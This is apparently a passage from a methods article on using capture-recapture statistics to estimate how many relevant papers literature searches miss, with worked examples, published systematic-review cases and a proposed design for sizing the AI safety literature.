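Every row fits the three observed counts equally well. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, points out that any single estimate of this kind needs an assumption the data can't test. Some statisticians therefore set a limit on how strong the dependence could be and report a range of totals. Assuming an odds ratio between 1 and 4.3, for example, gives a recall of 47% to 79%.

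### Why searches of the same field are usually dependent

Two keyword searches are dependent because both find a paper only if its authors used the expected words. Running one query on two databases makes this worse, since a paper that lacks the terms will be missed in both. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine learning models, shows that careful tuning doesn't remove the problem. Its single searcher developed a query against known relevant papers and ran it on arXiv and the computer science database DBLP. The query returned 126,244 records but still missed about one in seven of the known papers. Most of these either avoided the field's standard terms or were basic papers on model design whose abstracts never mentioned language models. A second query written by the same person would probably miss many of the same papers.

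Citation chasing is also dependent on a keyword search if it starts from that search's results, because its seed papers come from communities that use the search terms. Papers found by keywords also tend to cite each other, so chasing finds many of them again, which increases the overlap. Choosing the seeds another way, such as from a different group's survey, reduces this problem. Even then, any method will find famous papers more easily than obscure ones.

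When reviewers chase citations, they usually remove papers they already have before screening the new ones, as the TARCiS statement recommends. If they don't first record which papers both methods found, they lose the overlap that the estimate needs.

Language models that screen the same abstracts are dependent too. In Figalová and colleagues' test, two GPT-5.4 runs both kept 247 eligible papers, one run alone kept another 14, and the other alone kept another 15. From that overlap, capture-recapture would estimate that both runs had missed fewer than one eligible paper (14 × 15 ÷ 247 ≈ 0.85), but they had both missed 40.

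Dependence can also be negative, which makes the estimated total too high. If a team finds 300 relevant posts on the Alignment Forum and 200 relevant journal articles, with only 5 works in both, the formula gives a total of 12,000. But people who write forum posts often don't turn them into journal articles, so the small overlap reflects publishing habits more than the amount of missing work.

When the searches are positively dependent, the estimate is still useful as a rough minimum. Webster and Kemp argue that a lower bound on the number of missed papers is better than no estimate. They warn that the method fails worst when some papers are much harder to find than the rest, because both searchers will then overestimate how thorough they were.

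### Three or more searches

With three searches, the overlaps contain some information about dependence. *A Brief Survey of Capture-Recapture* (Fewster, 2015) describes the usual way to record the data, which gives each animal a "capture history" of zeros and ones. For example, 101 means the animal was caught the first and third times but not the second. Three searches have eight possible histories, and mapmakers can count the papers with every history except 000, which belongs to the papers that all three searches missed.

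A log-linear model predicts the number of papers with each history. It has a baseline, a term for how much each search finds and, if needed, a term for the dependence between each pair of searches. That makes seven terms for seven counts, which leaves no information for estimating whether the dependence between two searches changes with the third. The model has to assume that it doesn't. Under that assumption, the number of papers missed by all three is

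missed = (found by all three × only A × only B × only C) ÷ (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

Suppose a third search of the 800-paper field finds half the papers with standard vocabulary and 5% of the others. The expected counts, rounded to whole papers, are:

| Found by | Papers |
|---|---|
| A only | 95 |
| B only | 45 |
| C only | 51 |
| A and B only | 64 |
| A and C only | 78 |
| B and C only | 28 |
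| All three | 63 |

The searches have now found 424 papers and missed 376. A model that treats the searches as independent gives an estimate of about 58 missed papers. Adding terms for dependence between each of the three pairs of searches raises this to 63 × 95 × 45 × 51 ÷ (64 × 78 × 28), or about 98. This is closer, but it still implies 81% recall, when the true figure is 53%.

The log-linear model fails here because it wrongly assumes that the odds ratio between A and B is the same whether or not C found the paper. Nearly all the papers that C found use standard vocabulary, and within that group A and B are independent, so the odds ratio is only about 1.5. Among the papers that C missed, which are a mixture of both vocabulary groups, it is about 5.6. Nobody could calculate the second figure from the searches, because it depends on the number of papers that all three missed.

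Chao's lower bound takes a different approach and doesn't require papers to be equally easy to find. It uses the number of papers found exactly once and exactly twice. If many papers turn up once and few turn up twice, a lot of papers are hard to find, and many others have probably not turned up at all. For k searches,

missed ≥ ((k − 1) ÷ k) × (found once)² ÷ (2 × found twice)

The three searches found 95 + 45 + 51 = 191 papers once and 64 + 78 + 28 = 170 twice, so the bound is ⅔ × 191² ÷ 340, or about 72 missed papers. They actually missed 376, so the bound is correct but not very informative. It allows for some papers being harder to find than others, but papers with almost no chance of being found by any search barely affect the counts. It also assumes that a given paper is about equally easy for each search to find, and that the searches don't influence each other. When they do, the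 "lower bound" can be too high.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* applies the same idea to deciding when to stop screening papers chosen by a group of classifiers. This worked well in simulations on several collections, but it can estimate only how many relevant papers are left in the collection, not how many the original search missed.

A review of booster doses of hepatitis B vaccine shows how much the choice of model matters. In *Capture-recapture method for assessing publication bias*, Poorolajal, Haghdoost and colleagues (2010) found 34 eligible studies, 21 through databases, 26 through reference lists and 6 through conference records and personal contacts. They fitted eight log-linear models with different dependence terms. Six gave totals between 37 and 41, and the other two gave infinity. Statistical tests couldn't reject any of the models,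 and one that gave infinity fitted better than most.

The team chose the simplest model, which assumes the searches are independent and estimates 39 studies in total, implying a recall of 87%. Standard model-selection criteria favoured this model, but they tend to select simple models when data are scarce, and 34 studies are too few to show much about dependence between searches. The published interval of 4.2 to 6.2 missing studies is far too narrow because it assumes the chosen model is right.

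*Boosting qualifies capture-recapture methods for estimating the comprehensiveness of literature searches* (2011) uses reviews in gastroenterology and haematology to test a way of choosing the dependence terms automatically. Automatic selection makes the choice less arbitrary, but it still can't detect dependence that doesn't show up in the counts.

### What systematic reviewers have estimated

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, looked for randomised trials in ten years of *Diabetic Medicine*. They searched MEDLINE and separately went through the journal by hand. They found 115 trials both ways, 35 only in MEDLINE and 8 only by hand. They estimated a total of 160 (158 to 164), which suggests the two searches together missed about 2.

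These two methods differ more than two keyword searches do, which makes the estimate more believable. They may still miss the same trials, though. The MEDLINE search missed some because their abstracts didn't describe the study design, and a person skimming the journal could overlook those too. The result also covers only one journal, which MEDLINE indexed, so it can't show how many diabetes trials were in other journals. Reading by hand isn't a perfect reference standard, because the readers missed 35 of the 150 trials that the MEDLINE search found.

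Webster and Kemp applied their formula to the results of two people who had screened just over 8,000 records for a review of endometriosis. One found 177 relevant papers, the other found 265, and 171 were in both sets. The formula gives about 4 missed papers beyond the 271 they found. This estimate covers only papers missed during screening, not those the original search missed. Papers with unclear abstracts could also have misled both people.

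Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009), in *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule*, used the overlap among four medical databases to estimate how much research existed on computer tools that help doctors manage osteoporosis. After screening titles and abstracts, they had 1,246 potentially relevant articles of an estimated 1,838, or about 68%. After reading the full texts, they had 42 of an estimated 49. They report 81% recall at this stage, although 42 ÷ 49 is 86%.

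The two stages imply different numbers of missed relevant articles. About 3.4% of the 1,246 articles proved relevant. If the same share of the 592 missing ones were relevant, the search would have missed 20 relevant articles, not 7. One explanation is that clearly relevant articles are easier to find than marginal ones, which would also mean that articles have unequal chances of capture. Kastner and colleagues proposed using such estimates to decide when to stop searching, but said that more studies were needed.

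*Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* (2013) did the same for a review of ways to measure the quality of trauma care. The reviewers had 40 articles and estimated a total of 43 (40 to 46), which implied 93% recall. But they credited articles found through reference lists to the database that led them there, so a paper that the database query missed could count as one it had found. They would have learned more by treating reference lists as a separate source.

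Capture-recapture can also give a different answer from the usual tests for unpublished studies. Poorolajal and colleagues credit Bennett and colleagues with first using it for this purpose, in a review of strength training for older people. It suggested that 3 studies were missing, while trim and fill, a method that looks for gaps in the pattern of results, suggested 16. In the hepatitis review, capture-recapture suggested 5 missing studies and trim and fill suggested none. The methods measure different things. Real differences between studies can distort trim and fill's estimate, and capture-recapture can't detect studies that were never written up.

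A low estimate can be evidence that research on a subject is rare. Ferrante di Ruffano, Davenport and colleagues (2012), in *A capture-recapture analysis demonstrated that randomized controlled trials*, concluded that trials testing how diagnostic tests affect patients' health are rare. A similar claim about research on controlling untrusted AI would be convincing only if the searches differed a lot, because positive dependence between them would make the subject look rarer than it is.

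Loe and Jensen offer a rare comparison of a capture-recapture estimate with an outside count. They took two separately prepared reviews from 2007, which had 43 and 55 relevant references, 20 of them shared. The formula gave an estimated total of 118 papers, with a standard deviation of 14. A much longer review from 2010 listed 112 papers from before 2008. The agreement is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because Santo Fortunato wrote the 2010 review and co-wrote one of the 2007 reviews. Papers he didn't know about could be missing from both, and the list of 112 may be incomplete.

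Loe and Jensen had less success when they compared the top 500 results of Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic Search and Web of Science for 50 search phrases. They didn't screen the results for relevance. For a vague phrase such as "rechargeable batteries", the engines returned lists that barely overlapped, so the estimated total kept growing as they went further down the lists.

Theodoro tested the method by estimating how many of AI agents' actions were missing from all of several incomplete sources, then comparing the estimates with the true count from a separate complete record. In a live test, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs that passed the study's integrity checks. One source was a record of what had changed by the end of the run, a different kind of evidence from the logs. With only the two logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277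 runs.

Simulations in the same study showed how easily the method fails. Matching records by exact identifiers gave intervals that contained the true count about 95% of the time. Matching them by what the action did lowered this to 89% in one setting and 40% in another. In a third test, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that were missing from the other source. The intervals then contained the true count only 19% of the time, but they were barely wider than before, and a user could not have detected the problem from the results.

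Few researchers who evaluate literature searches use capture-recapture. *Systematic review identifies six metrics and one method* (Cooper, Varley-Campbell and colleagues, 2018) examined 50 health studies that compared database searches with other ways of finding papers. Two used capture-recapture, while 46 used hand searching as the reference standard. Cooper and colleagues cite the criticism that users of the method have not looked closely enough at whether their samples are independent.

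### How to do it for AI safety

No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to estimate the size of the AI safety literature. A team could do this with existing tools, but the team would need at least one source in which a paper's chance of appearing doesn't depend on its vocabulary or fame.

The population should be one that every source covers, such as the papers that first appeared on arXiv in 2025 and meet a written definition of AI safety. Forum posts and company reports would need a separate estimate. Four sources would be useful:

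- a keyword query
- citation chasing from seed papers that didn't come from the query
- a list compiled by people who follow the field, such as the *Shallow review*, limited to its arXiv papers
- a random sample of all arXiv papers in the relevant categories, read without regard to whether another source found them

The random sample matters most. In the 800-paper field, suppose readers sample a tenth of the corpus and find 80 relevant papers. About 37 of them will be among the 373 that searches A and B found. Chapman's formula gives 374 × 81 ÷ 38 − 1 ≈ 796, with an interval of 623 to 969. That interval is over four times as wide as the one from comparing A with B, but it contains the true total. The team could also use the other 43 papers to see what both searches miss and to estimate the dependence between the searches directly.

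If the corpus had 20,000 papers, a tenth would be 2,000 abstracts, or about a month's reading for one person. A language model could read all 20,000, but that would be another search that misses certain kinds of papers, not a random sample.

Matching preprints to published versions by exact title alone would miss papers whose titles changed, which would inflate the estimate. If 5% of true matches were missed, the total would be about 5% too high. The team could first match arXiv numbers and DOIs, then look for similar titles with at least one author in common, and finally have a person check the doubtful pairs. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* used approximate matching on title, authors, date and journal, because the citations in reviews often differ slightly from database records. Every version of a paper should also take the date of the earliest one.

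The same people should judge relevance for all the sources, without knowing where each paper came from. Otherwise a difference in strictness will look like a small overlap. The team should then publish:

- the definition, the date range and the date of each search
- the number of papers with each capture history, from which readers can recalculate everything
- the matching rules, with estimates that count the doubtful pairs first as matches and then as different papers
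- the results of several models, including those that fit almost as well as the preferred one
- a range of totals for different strengths of dependence

Estimates for single topics would be worth publishing only if the topic is large. If two searches found 5 and 6 papers on a topic and shared 2, Chapman's formula would give an estimate of 13 papers, with an interval from the 9 papers found to about 20. The estimate would be 20 if the searches shared one paper, and 9.5 if they shared three, when they would have found 8.
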